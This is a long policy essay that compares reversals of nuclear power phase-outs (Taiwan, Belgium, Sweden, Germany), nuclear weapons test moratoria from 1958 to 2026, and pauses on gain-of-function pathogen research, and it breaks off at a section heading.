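Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) opposed nuclear power from its early years. It took office in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025 and wrote the deadline into law. It phased out the reactors by letting their 40-year licences run out.

In a referendum in November 2018, Taiwan's voters removed the phase-out deadline from the law. Two months later, the economy minister announced that there would still be no extensions or restarts, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The reactors kept closing on schedule, and the last one, at the Maanshan plant, shut down in May 2025. The repeal made no practical difference because ending the phase-out also required renewing the reactors' licences, which the government did not want to do.

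Taiwanese voters have since answered three more questions about nuclear power.

| Vote | Question | Same day as an election | Yes votes | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Remove the 2025 deadline from the law? | Yes | 5.9 million | 59% |
| December 2021 | Finish an abandoned fourth plant? | No | 3.8 million | 47% |
| August 2025 | Restart Maanshan if the regulator finds it safe? | No | 4.3 million | 74% |
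| November 2026 | Abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy? | Yes | 7.4 million | 62% |

To pass, a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, and the yes votes must equal at least a quarter of the electorate, or about five million votes. The August 2025 proposal won easily among those who voted but failed because it had too few yes votes. People often mistakenly say that it missed a turnout threshold.

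The November 2026 proposal won a smaller share of the vote than the August 2025 one but passed comfortably. In 2025, the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and its allies had changed the referendum law so that referendums could again be held on the same day as elections. Turnout was 62.79%, compared with 29.53% in August 2025, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). Because the questions were different, the smaller share does not show that support fell, but there is no sign of a surge in support either. Holding the referendum on election day was probably the immediate cause of the result.

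The KMT argued for a stable supply, affordable prices and enough electricity for the chip and AI industries. Its question asked voters about using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy", which is not neutral wording. Safety played little part in the campaign, and there was little debate of any kind. According to ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, told the Associated Press that he had barely seen the issue in the campaign and that the KMT had used it to bring out its voters.

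The policy had also begun to change before the vote. Days before Maanshan closed, the KMT and its allies passed a law that let reactors run for 60 years instead of 40. President Lai Ching-te, of the DPP, had said he would not rule out nuclear power, and in March 2026 the state power company submitted a plan to restart the plant. The referendum made it harder for the government to abandon that plan but did not set a date for a restart. The cabinet repeated that restarting the plant would require assured safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus. The government could dispute indefinitely whether the third condition had been met, although 62% of the vote is a reasonable start toward consensus.

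### Belgium and Sweden

Belgium's 2003 law banned new reactors and required the seven existing ones to close after 40 years, by 2025. Three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to keep the two newest running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out and the ban on new plants by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The Greens had helped pass the 2003 law and were in government in 2022, but they went into opposition in February 2025. The gas shock led the government to keep two reactors open even while the Greens were in office, but parliament repealed the law only after they had left.

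Sweden took much longer to repeal its ban. Parliament dropped the 2010 phase-out deadline in 1997, once it was clear that the country could not replace half its electricity in time. Two reactors near Copenhagen closed anyway, in 1999 and 2005, partly because Denmark objected. The government then proposed allowing new reactors, but only to replace old ones at existing sites and never more than ten. Electricity Forum's *Most Swedes support nuclear energy* cites a January 2008 poll that found 48% in favour of building reactors and 39% against. Parliament passed the bill in 2010 by 174 votes to 172, and a right-wing majority removed the limits on number and location in late 2023.

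Sweden narrowed its phase-out gradually. The first two steps came long before the gas shock of 2022, so gas prices cannot explain why Sweden began to reverse course. Climate targets and the difficulty of replacing so much electricity are more likely reasons. The events of 2022, including an election in which the parties that wanted to expand nuclear power won a narrow majority, mostly explain when the last restrictions were lifted.

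### Germany's exit and England's fracking moratorium

Germany closed its last three reactors on 15 April 2023, despite strong reasons to keep them. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports in 2021, and a poll for the broadcaster ARD at the time of the closure found that 59% of Germans thought the nuclear phase-out was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

The German government had postponed the closure by only three and a half months. The Greens, whose movement had grown out of the campaign against nuclear power, ran the economy ministry. The Free Democrats wanted a longer extension, and in October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering the short one. The companies did not press for a longer one. They had planned for a fixed closing date for eleven years, and had stopped both ordering fuel and training operators.

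An earlier reversal of Germany's nuclear exit did not last. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years, but a few months later the Fukushima accident led her to abandon the extension. The long notice period that followed did more to secure the exit than public opinion did. The owners have been dismantling the plants since 2023, so a future government would have to change the law and pay to rebuild them. Századvég, a Hungarian think tank, notes growing calls to restart German reactors or build new ones. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the exit a strategic mistake, but his coalition agreement contained no plan to undo it.

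The same gas shock briefly ended England's moratorium on fracking (breaking underground rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas). The British government had imposed it in November 2019, after drilling near Blackpool set off a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, and said it would last until "compelling new evidence" showed that fracking could be done safely. Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium on 22 September 2022, the same day it published a British Geological Survey review that found forecasting such earthquakes was still a scientific challenge. The business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, argued that the country should tolerate more risk for the sake of its energy supply. Many Conservative MPs disagreed because their 2019 manifesto had promised to keep the moratorium, and a chaotic parliamentary vote on fracking on 19 October contributed to Truss's resignation the next day. Rishi Sunak's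 government reinstated the moratorium on 27 October, before any company had fracked a well. Neither lifting the moratorium nor reinstating it depended on new evidence about earthquakes.

### Younger generations and changed minds

Young adults have no memory of Chernobyl, and some barely remember Fukushima. It is tempting to conclude that support for nuclear power has grown because people who remember the accidents are dying. A simple approximation gives a sense of how much this can explain:

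change from turnover ≈ r × (S_new − S_old)

Here r is the share of the electorate that has been replaced since the first poll, S_new is support among people who have joined the electorate, and S_old is support among those who have left. Over short periods r is small, at between 1% and 2% a year in most rich countries.

In Switzerland, the pollster gfs.bern found that support for the "Stop the Blackout" initiative rose from 46% to 55% in one year. Even if every new voter had supported it and every voter who died had opposed it, this would have added less than two of those nine points. Sampling error of about three points in each poll could explain some of the rest, but not all.

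The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59% of Americans supported more nuclear power, up 16 points from 2020. About 8% of American adults had come of age in that time. Even if they were 20 points more favourable than the people they replaced, generational turnover would explain less than two of the 16 points. Italian support seems to have risen even faster, from a third in 2021 to about 55% in June 2026, though the two polls asked different questions. Turnover can explain only a few points of that rise too.

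Younger cohorts probably account for around a tenth of the rise since about 2020, and people changing their minds for the rest. This share is a rough estimate because it depends on the assumed gap between cohorts, but no plausible gap would make generational turnover the main cause.

Generational turnover could matter more over several decades. The SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked Swedes about the long-term use of nuclear power since the 1980s. In 1987, 73% wanted to phase it out and 17% wanted to use it. By 2025, 32% wanted to phase it out and 52% wanted to use it, according to *Ännu ett energival* (Rönnerstrand, 2026). About three-fifths of today's Swedish adults were children or not yet born in 1987. But even if support among them were 20 points higher than among older Swedes, that would explain only about 12 of the 35 points that support gained. The rest would have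 to come from people who lived through Chernobyl as adults and later came to accept nuclear power.

Politics probably changed some of those minds. Holmberg and Rönnerstrand's *Kärnkraftsopinionens ideologiska förankring* (2025) shows that Swedes on the left and right held much the same views on nuclear power in the mid-1970s. The two sides are now clearly divided, with 77% of people on the right wanting to use nuclear power in 2025, against 35% on the left. Support has grown on both sides since the 1980s, but much more on the right, where party leaders made nuclear power a cause.

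Support can also fall quickly, which turnover cannot explain. In Gallup's American polls, it dropped from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, when fuel was cheap, and recovered to 61% by 2025. This may be partly because most people hold their views loosely. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute's review of fifty years of research, found that Americans rarely think about nuclear power unless a pollster asks, and that the benefits people see in it predict their support better than the risks do. That would explain how a gas shock could change opinion without new facts about safety.

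Views on nuclear power still differ between generations in some countries. Americans born in the 1990s or later are less likely to oppose nuclear energy, according to research by Gupta and colleagues summarised in the Aspen Global Change Institute's *August 2024 Research Review* (2024). In Italy, support in the June 2026 poll was strongest among young people.

Kitada (2024) examined polls from before and after Fukushima to explain a similar age gap in Japan. Young people had become more favourable to nuclear power than older people since the accident, which she attributed to age groups changing their attitudes by different amounts. In her own surveys of people in their twenties and sixties, the younger group was less aware of the risks and knew fewer negative facts about nuclear power. Some of their support may therefore be fragile, since they would quickly learn those facts after another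 accident.

In Germany the age gap was reversed. In the ARD poll of April 2023, adults under 35 were the only age group in which more people thought the nuclear exit right than wrong, by 50% to 39%. They had grown up with a strong green movement and a school curriculum that treated the exit as settled policy. Generational change does not favour nuclear power everywhere, because young people's views depend on what they have heard about it.

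### A vote inside the Green Party

Opponents of a technology sometimes change their own policy. In October 2026, members of the Green Party of England and Wales voted at their conference to drop a commitment to phase out nuclear power. *Green party drops longstanding opposition to nuclear power* (2026), a Guardian article that the anti-nuclear website nuclear-news reprinted, describes the new policy as case by case. Wind and solar remain the priority, but the party's elected representatives may support a particular reactor if they think it makes sense.

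The party's opposition had come from its campaign against nuclear weapons, one of its founding causes, so accident statistics were never likely to settle the matter. Supporters of the motion instead cited climate change. Eugene McCarthy, who co-founded the group Greens for Nuclear, said that the crisis was too urgent to exclude an option because of an accident in the 1980s. Andrew Stirling, an academic who has advised the government on nuclear policy, called the motion "completely irrational" on the grounds that renewable energy with storage cuts emissions faster and more cheaply. This is a serious objection to building new reactors, but it applies less to keeping existing ones, because their construction has already caused much of their emissions.

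Carla Denyer, a Green MP, had dismissed nuclear power in 2023 as slow and expensive. The party's leader, Zack Polanski, had compared investing in new reactors to "creating a fax machine". After the vote, Denyer said she would keep existing plants running and consider new ones "very carefully". She still had doubts about cost but had mostly stopped opposing nuclear power on principle.

It is hard to know how many members changed their minds as Denyer did. The party's membership more than doubled in the months after Polanski became leader in September 2025, and the new members had not taken part in the old arguments. Because a party can replace most of its members in a year while an electorate takes decades, the conference vote could reflect turnover even though the national polls mostly do not. Finland's Greens had made a similar change in 2022. Positive views of nuclear power in Finland had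 grown from a quarter of people to more than 60% over four decades, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Energy Public Support Remains at All-Time High in Finland*.

The British vote changed no law, since Britain had never banned nuclear power and the Greens were not in government. But green parties supplied the votes for the German and Belgian phase-outs, and a ban loses its most willing defenders if such a party stops insisting on a phase-out in coalition talks.

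### Reactors after repeal

Ending a ban has rarely led quickly to a new plant. In Sweden, the longest test, parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010. Over the next ten years the owners closed four old reactors, mostly because electricity prices were low, and replaced none of them. In August 2025 the state-owned utility Vattenfall was still choosing between two suppliers of small reactors, and by then the government had offered loans and price guarantees to get new reactors built.

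Two more Belgian reactors closed in the seven months after parliament repealed the phase-out. The repeal allowed them to stay open but did not oblige anyone to run them. Their operator, the French company Engie, had spent years preparing to leave the business and did not want to change its plans.

Italy's new law does not authorise any plant or name a site. The government has 12 months to write detailed rules, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). Nuward, a French developer, and its partners hope to have a small reactor working in Italy by 2035. Industry estimates suggest one 300-megawatt unit would cost €3 billion to €6 billion. The country also has no permanent store for the waste from its first nuclear programme. Michele Governatori of the climate think tank ECCO welcomed the legal framework but expected it to show that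 private investors had little interest in building plants.

Organisers of the Swiss campaign for repeal similarly admit that ending the ban would only create a legal basis for considering a project, with no guarantee that anyone builds one, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The law would also require any applicant to show that it had secured the money. Presenting repeal this way is good tactics, because voters find it easier to keep an option open than to approve a reactor near their home. It also makes a vote for repeal weaker evidence of support for nuclear power than a vote for a particular plant would be.

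Taiwan may be the first of these places to generate electricity as a result of repeal, because its existing Maanshan plant could restart in about two years if the regulator approves. Restarting a closed reactor is much cheaper than building one, but it is no longer possible once dismantling begins. The effects of a nuclear ban are therefore easiest to undo in the first years after a closure. After that, repeal does little more than allow new reactors to be built.

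## Nuclear test moratoria and the return to testing

Rivals matter more to a government's decisions about nuclear weapons tests than to its decisions about nuclear power, because tests show whether a new warhead works and a rival that keeps testing may pull ahead. The Soviet Union ended a pause in 1961 and another in 1987, and France ended one in 1995. The American moratorium has held since 1992, although in October 2025 President Trump announced that testing would restart.

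### A pause without a treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The fallout frightened people around the world, especially after an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. President Eisenhower saw a propaganda opportunity and told advisers that year that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot". The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, wanted to keep testing.

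In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests on its own. That summer, scientists from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect a hidden test. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection.

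The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union", as he recalled in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). All three countries rushed through more tests before the talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union fired a few more after that. Eisenhower still decided not to resume testing. The moratorium began without a signed agreement or monitoring posts.

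The negotiators were supposed to use the time to agree on a permanent ban, but new American data made that harder. In January 1959 the United States told the Soviet delegates that earthquakes resembling underground explosions were far more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so a treaty would need many more inspections. Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that it took several years to find the mistake. Edward Teller, who directed one of the American weapons laboratories, also argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity, a technique now called decoupling.

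Eisenhower extended the suspension to the end of 1959. According to *Time*, the Soviet Union responded that it would not resume testing until another country did. On 29 December, with no treaty in sight, Eisenhower let the American commitment expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The moratorium rested on these two promises for its last twenty months.

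France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union could argue that these tests met its condition for resuming its own, since France belonged to the Western alliance. But it waited eighteen months after the first French test to resume, which suggests that the French tests were more an excuse than its main reason.

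The negotiators came closest to a deal that spring. They agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which would be subject to a moratorium, and left their leaders to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the planned summit collapsed.

### The Soviet resumption of 1961

In July 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists at a Kremlin meeting that testing would resume. Only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would teach them little and damage international security. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August and tested on 1 September. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September and atmospheric testing the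 following April.

American intelligence agencies analysed the Soviet motives within a week, in a secret paper now available as the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought the underlying cause was pressure from Soviet generals, who had a growing list of untested weapons and had been asking for tests for some time, most urgently for a warhead that could destroy incoming missiles. In the agencies' view, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When it didn't, the confrontation over West Berlin prompted them to go ahead, because they wanted to intimidate the Western powers into concessions there.

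The Soviet Union began preparing for the tests well before it announced them. Herbert Scoville of the CIA estimated that it had been organising supplies since the spring of 1961 and had pursued design work vigorously since 1958, according to the minutes in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The moratorium covered only explosions, so these preparations did not break it. Participants in the same discussion worried that even a signed treaty would not prevent them. The Soviet Union then held more tests in four months than in any earlier year. Some people fear that a hardware overhang would cause a similar jump after a pause on AI.

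| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These totals include underground tests, and other counts differ slightly.

American laboratories also kept working during the pause. Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments in which nuclear material released energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, and officials decided that these were not weapons tests. But the United States was not ready for a large series of tests in September 1961. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe later found that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas, Time reported in 1962. President Kennedy concluded that scientists could not be expected to keep preparing tests that might never take place, according to The Harvard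 Crimson.

Better verification would probably not have saved the moratorium, because the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. It might have helped earlier, by making a treaty possible while both sides still wanted one. The larger problem was that the pause favored the side that was ahead, which gave the other side a reason to end it. Bethe had advised Eisenhower in 1958 that a ban would preserve America's technical lead.

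### The narrower treaty of 1963

In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests in Nevada while talks continued, but said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that he had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium on testing".

The United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about how many inspections of suspicious tremors to allow each year. The United States first asked for twenty, later considered eight to ten enough, and under Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three and would not go higher. He regarded inspectors as spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A total ban failed over a gap of about three inspections a year, though the two sides had also not agreed on how inspectors would work.

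The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for an agreement. By July 1963 their negotiators had given up on banning underground tests and agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate later approved it by 80 votes to 19.

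The partial ban was much easier to check. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country responsible, so no country needed to admit inspectors. The ban also removed most of the fallout, which had turned the public against testing.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty lasted mainly because it restricted the weapons laboratories so little. They could keep improving warheads through underground tests, and the American military chiefs supported the treaty only on condition that this work continued. None of the three original signatories has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but this did not lead the signatories to resume. Neither country was close to overtaking the superpowers, which could match any advance by testing underground. The treaty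 is an exception to the idea that one defector ends a moratorium.

The drawback of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was that underground testing became routine. The treaty did a great deal for public health but little to slow the arms race, and the superpowers faced less public pressure to ban all tests once the fallout was gone.

### One-sided pauses and France's return to testing

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the pause several times and let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which made a ban easier to verify. President Reagan's government did not want a ban and kept testing, because it considered tests necessary for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

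The end of the Cold War led to new moratoria. The Soviet Union announced another in October 1991, President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, and the US Congress halted American tests that autumn. Mitterrand kept the French suspension in place even though China continued testing.

Jacques Chirac, who succeeded François Mitterrand in May 1995, announced within a month that France would hold eight more tests in the South Pacific and then sign a permanent ban. He argued that Mitterrand had stopped testing slightly too early. French scientists wanted to certify a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. No rival had newly provoked France. It resumed testing because the election brought in a president who wanted to complete a military programme that the moratorium had left unfinished.

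The first test, in September, set off riots in Tahiti. Australia and New Zealand led the diplomatic protests, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and polls showed that most French people opposed the tests. In August, France had backed a treaty that would ban even the smallest nuclear explosions, and the United States adopted the same position a day later. Chirac ended the series in January 1996, after six tests.

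Chirac had promised from the start to finish testing by May, so the protests don't explain why France stopped. They may have led him to drop two tests and finish some months early, and they probably made it harder for him to back out of his promise to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. France signed it that September, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled its test site. Chirac's scientists had obtained the data that made a permanent stop acceptable to them. China also finished work on a smaller warhead before it stopped testing in July 1996, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*.

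### The American moratorium since 1992

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The American moratorium therefore remains voluntary.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes an unusually explicit condition in the 1992 law, which bars American tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the prohibition is lifted. India met that condition in May 1998, and Pakistan answered with its own tests within weeks. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The legal ban therefore ended more than 28 years ago, but five presidents continued the moratorium as policy. None of those countries threatened the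 American lead in nuclear weapons.

Since 1993, US laboratories have also maintained the arsenal without nuclear explosions, using supercomputer simulations, inspections of old warheads and subcritical experiments. These experiments squeeze nuclear material with ordinary explosives but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories had carried out 34 of them by May 2024. That August the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme, said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

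The American substitutes for testing rest on the results of 1,054 tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in 2025 that a return to testing would mostly help Russia and China catch up. Much the same American lead that made the Soviet Union want to test in 1961 now makes the moratorium benefit the United States.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which put it in the same legal position as the United States. It said it would test only if the Americans did. According to RT's *Захарова* (2026), the Russian foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the country was still observing its moratorium.

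### Trump's order and the accusations against China

On 30 October 2025, after Russia had announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone, Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. That department does not test warheads, as Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, and some people thought he meant missiles. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would be "noncritical". CNN reported that the order had not changed the NNSA's policy and that no explosion was being planned.

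In February 2026 the administration added a justification when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly testing a weapon on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

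The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. The treaty organisation's sensors recorded two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart that day. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more and that these events were far smaller. Norwegian seismologists found a signal that resembled an explosion in some ways but could also have come from an earthquake.

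Decoupling makes the problem worse. The apparent size of a muffled explosion is roughly:

apparent yield = actual yield ÷ decoupling factor

The largest recorded reduction in an explosion's apparent size is a factor of 70, in a salt cavity. In hard rock, such as the granite at China's test site, American experts expect a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Sensors tuned to a known test site may detect an explosion that small, but identifying it as a nuclear test is harder. A test of several hundred tons could help China improve its warhead designs, so the suspicion that it has tested matters even if it is wrong.

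The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force. If the United States, China and the other holdouts had ratified it, the United States could have asked inspectors to investigate the violation it accuses China of. The definition of a test is also disputed. According to the Hoover Institution, Russia and China have declared moratoria without specifying what they count as a test. American officials apply a standard of zero nuclear yield, which the Los Alamos experiments of 1960 would have violated.

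As of early December 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive testing. Wright said in May that there was no need to, though he and the NNSA's head acknowledged that the president could order it anyway (Exchange Monitor, *Wright*, 2026). Exchange Monitor has reported that a full test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare and a simple one six to ten months. In November, the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey called for tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack (Bolt, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*, 2026).

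The administration has also tried to improve verification. Around the start of October, the government set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect a decoupled test, as Trevithick (2026) describes in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. Days later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that Washington was pressing for the two countries to let each other visit their nuclear sites. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and has long campaigned for the treaty, wants the nuclear powers to agree on such measures at their old test sites without waiting for ratification, according to the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Visits would not reveal what happened in June 2020, but they could make it harder for the US or China to cite a suspected test as its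 reason for resuming testing.

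## Gain-of-function research, paused, resumed and then banned

The Trump administration has cited a suspected Chinese nuclear test to justify resuming testing. In pathogen research, by contrast, a suspected laboratory accident helped persuade the same administration to reinstate a halt that Trump's first administration had lifted in 2017.

### What the research is and why scientists do it

In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism's genes to give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one. Most of this work is uncontroversial. The dispute is about the small part in which scientists alter a virus or other germ in ways that could make it spread more easily or cause worse disease.

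Gain-of-function researchers want to know which natural mutations to watch for. Flu viruses mutate constantly, and in 1997 a bird flu called H5N1 began to infect people at poultry markets in Hong Kong. Officials ended the outbreak by destroying the city's chickens, which worked only because the virus was not spreading between people. If researchers knew which mutations would let it do so, health agencies could look for them in birds and start on a vaccine early. Critics reply that an altered virus could escape, and that published results could help someone who wanted to start an epidemic.

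After years of debate, people still disagree about how useful the research is. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed publications from 2019 to 2024 and interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). It found broad agreement that the work can be dangerous, but no broad agreement on the extent to which it had directly led to vaccines or treatments.

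### The bird flu experiments and the voluntary pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each reported making a version of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. A virus as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as ordinary flu could cause a worse pandemic than any on record. The actual danger was probably smaller, because mild cases of H5N1 often go uncounted and Fouchier's ferrets survived when they caught the altered virus through the air.

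In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked two journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the flu experiments. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments, to give governments time to discuss them. The board dropped its objection to publication in March after seeing revised papers, and both appeared by June.

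The pause lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared that it had served its purpose, because the World Health Organization had issued safety advice and several governments had reviewed their rules. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions, including the United States, to wait. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released two documents on new rules the next month.

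The flu researchers stopped voluntarily, as the molecular biologists had in 1974, and the condition for restarting was loose enough that they could decide for themselves when they had met it. But the biologists had at least agreed on a new approach to containment at Asilomar. By 2013 the flu researchers had mainly spent more time talking, and the scientists who thought the experiments were too dangerous had not changed their minds.

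### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, Americans learned of several lapses at federal laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had potentially exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and another CDC laboratory had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these lapses involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they gave examples to critics who had argued that even the best laboratories make mistakes. That July a group of scientists called for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic germs until someone had assessed the risks and benefits.

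On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make the viruses that cause flu, SARS or MERS more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The Lincoln Daily News article *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* links the decision to the laboratory breaches. The breaches were probably only the trigger, since the dispute over the ferret experiments had already lasted three years.

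The pause halted 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, according to Francis Collins, then its director. Almost half of the projects had therefore resumed before the pause officially ended.

Officials said funding would stay frozen until the government had assessed the research and adopted a policy for it, which they hoped to do in 2015. They did not say how safe the experiments would have to be.

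### The attempt to measure the risk

Two critics of the research, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby, published an estimate of the danger in December 2014. They multiplied two numbers:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = P(an accident starts a pandemic in that year) × deaths in the pandemic

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used infection records from American laboratories to estimate the probability that an accidental infection would start a pandemic. They put it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory worked with a deadly, contagious flu virus. Such a pandemic might kill anywhere from about 20 million people to more than a billion, which gave an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

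Fouchier replied that his own laboratory, with its extra safeguards and vaccinated staff, would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate of the probability was more than three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest. The two sides disagreed about two questions on which nobody had good data: how often trained people make mistakes in a well-run laboratory, and whether an altered virus that spreads among ferrets would also spread among people.

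NIH then paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, about $1 million to study the risks and benefits. The firm's report ran to more than 1,000 pages and mostly compared altered viruses with the natural strains that laboratories already handled. The firm found that only a few kinds of change would add much to the risk, such as making a coronavirus more contagious. It could not estimate the absolute risk with any confidence, because laboratories did not report accidents consistently enough.

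The advisory board used this study in its final report of May 2016. The board concluded that a small subset of the work, which it called "gain-of-function research of concern", needed more oversight. It thought some experiments should not go ahead because their benefits would not justify the risks. It did not list these experiments, and recommended reviewing each proposal before funding it.

### Why the pause ended in December 2017

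In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the White House science office described the kind of review that would allow a department to lift the pause. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published its framework for such reviews eleven months later, on 19 December 2017, and NIH removed the pause the same day. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gives the framework as the reason, and BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) describes it as a condition for lifting the ban.

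The pause ended mainly because officials finished a process. The risk study and the board's report had been available for more than eighteen months, and no important finding about safety had come out since. Evidence had helped earlier, because the Gryphon study gave the board grounds to worry about only a few kinds of experiment. If it had found most of the work extremely dangerous, the board would probably have recommended something stricter. But the study did little to resolve the main dispute from 2014, over how likely an accident was.

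Officials also had a reason to resume the research. A bird flu called H7N9 had infected more than 1,500 people and killed about 40% of them, according to NPR's report in WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017). Biologists wanted to know which mutations might let it spread. NPR said the decision to lift the funding moratorium might mark "the end of a long saga", according to the press summary in KFF Health News' *Federal moratorium lifted on funding to make germs more lethal*.

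### A review that examined three projects

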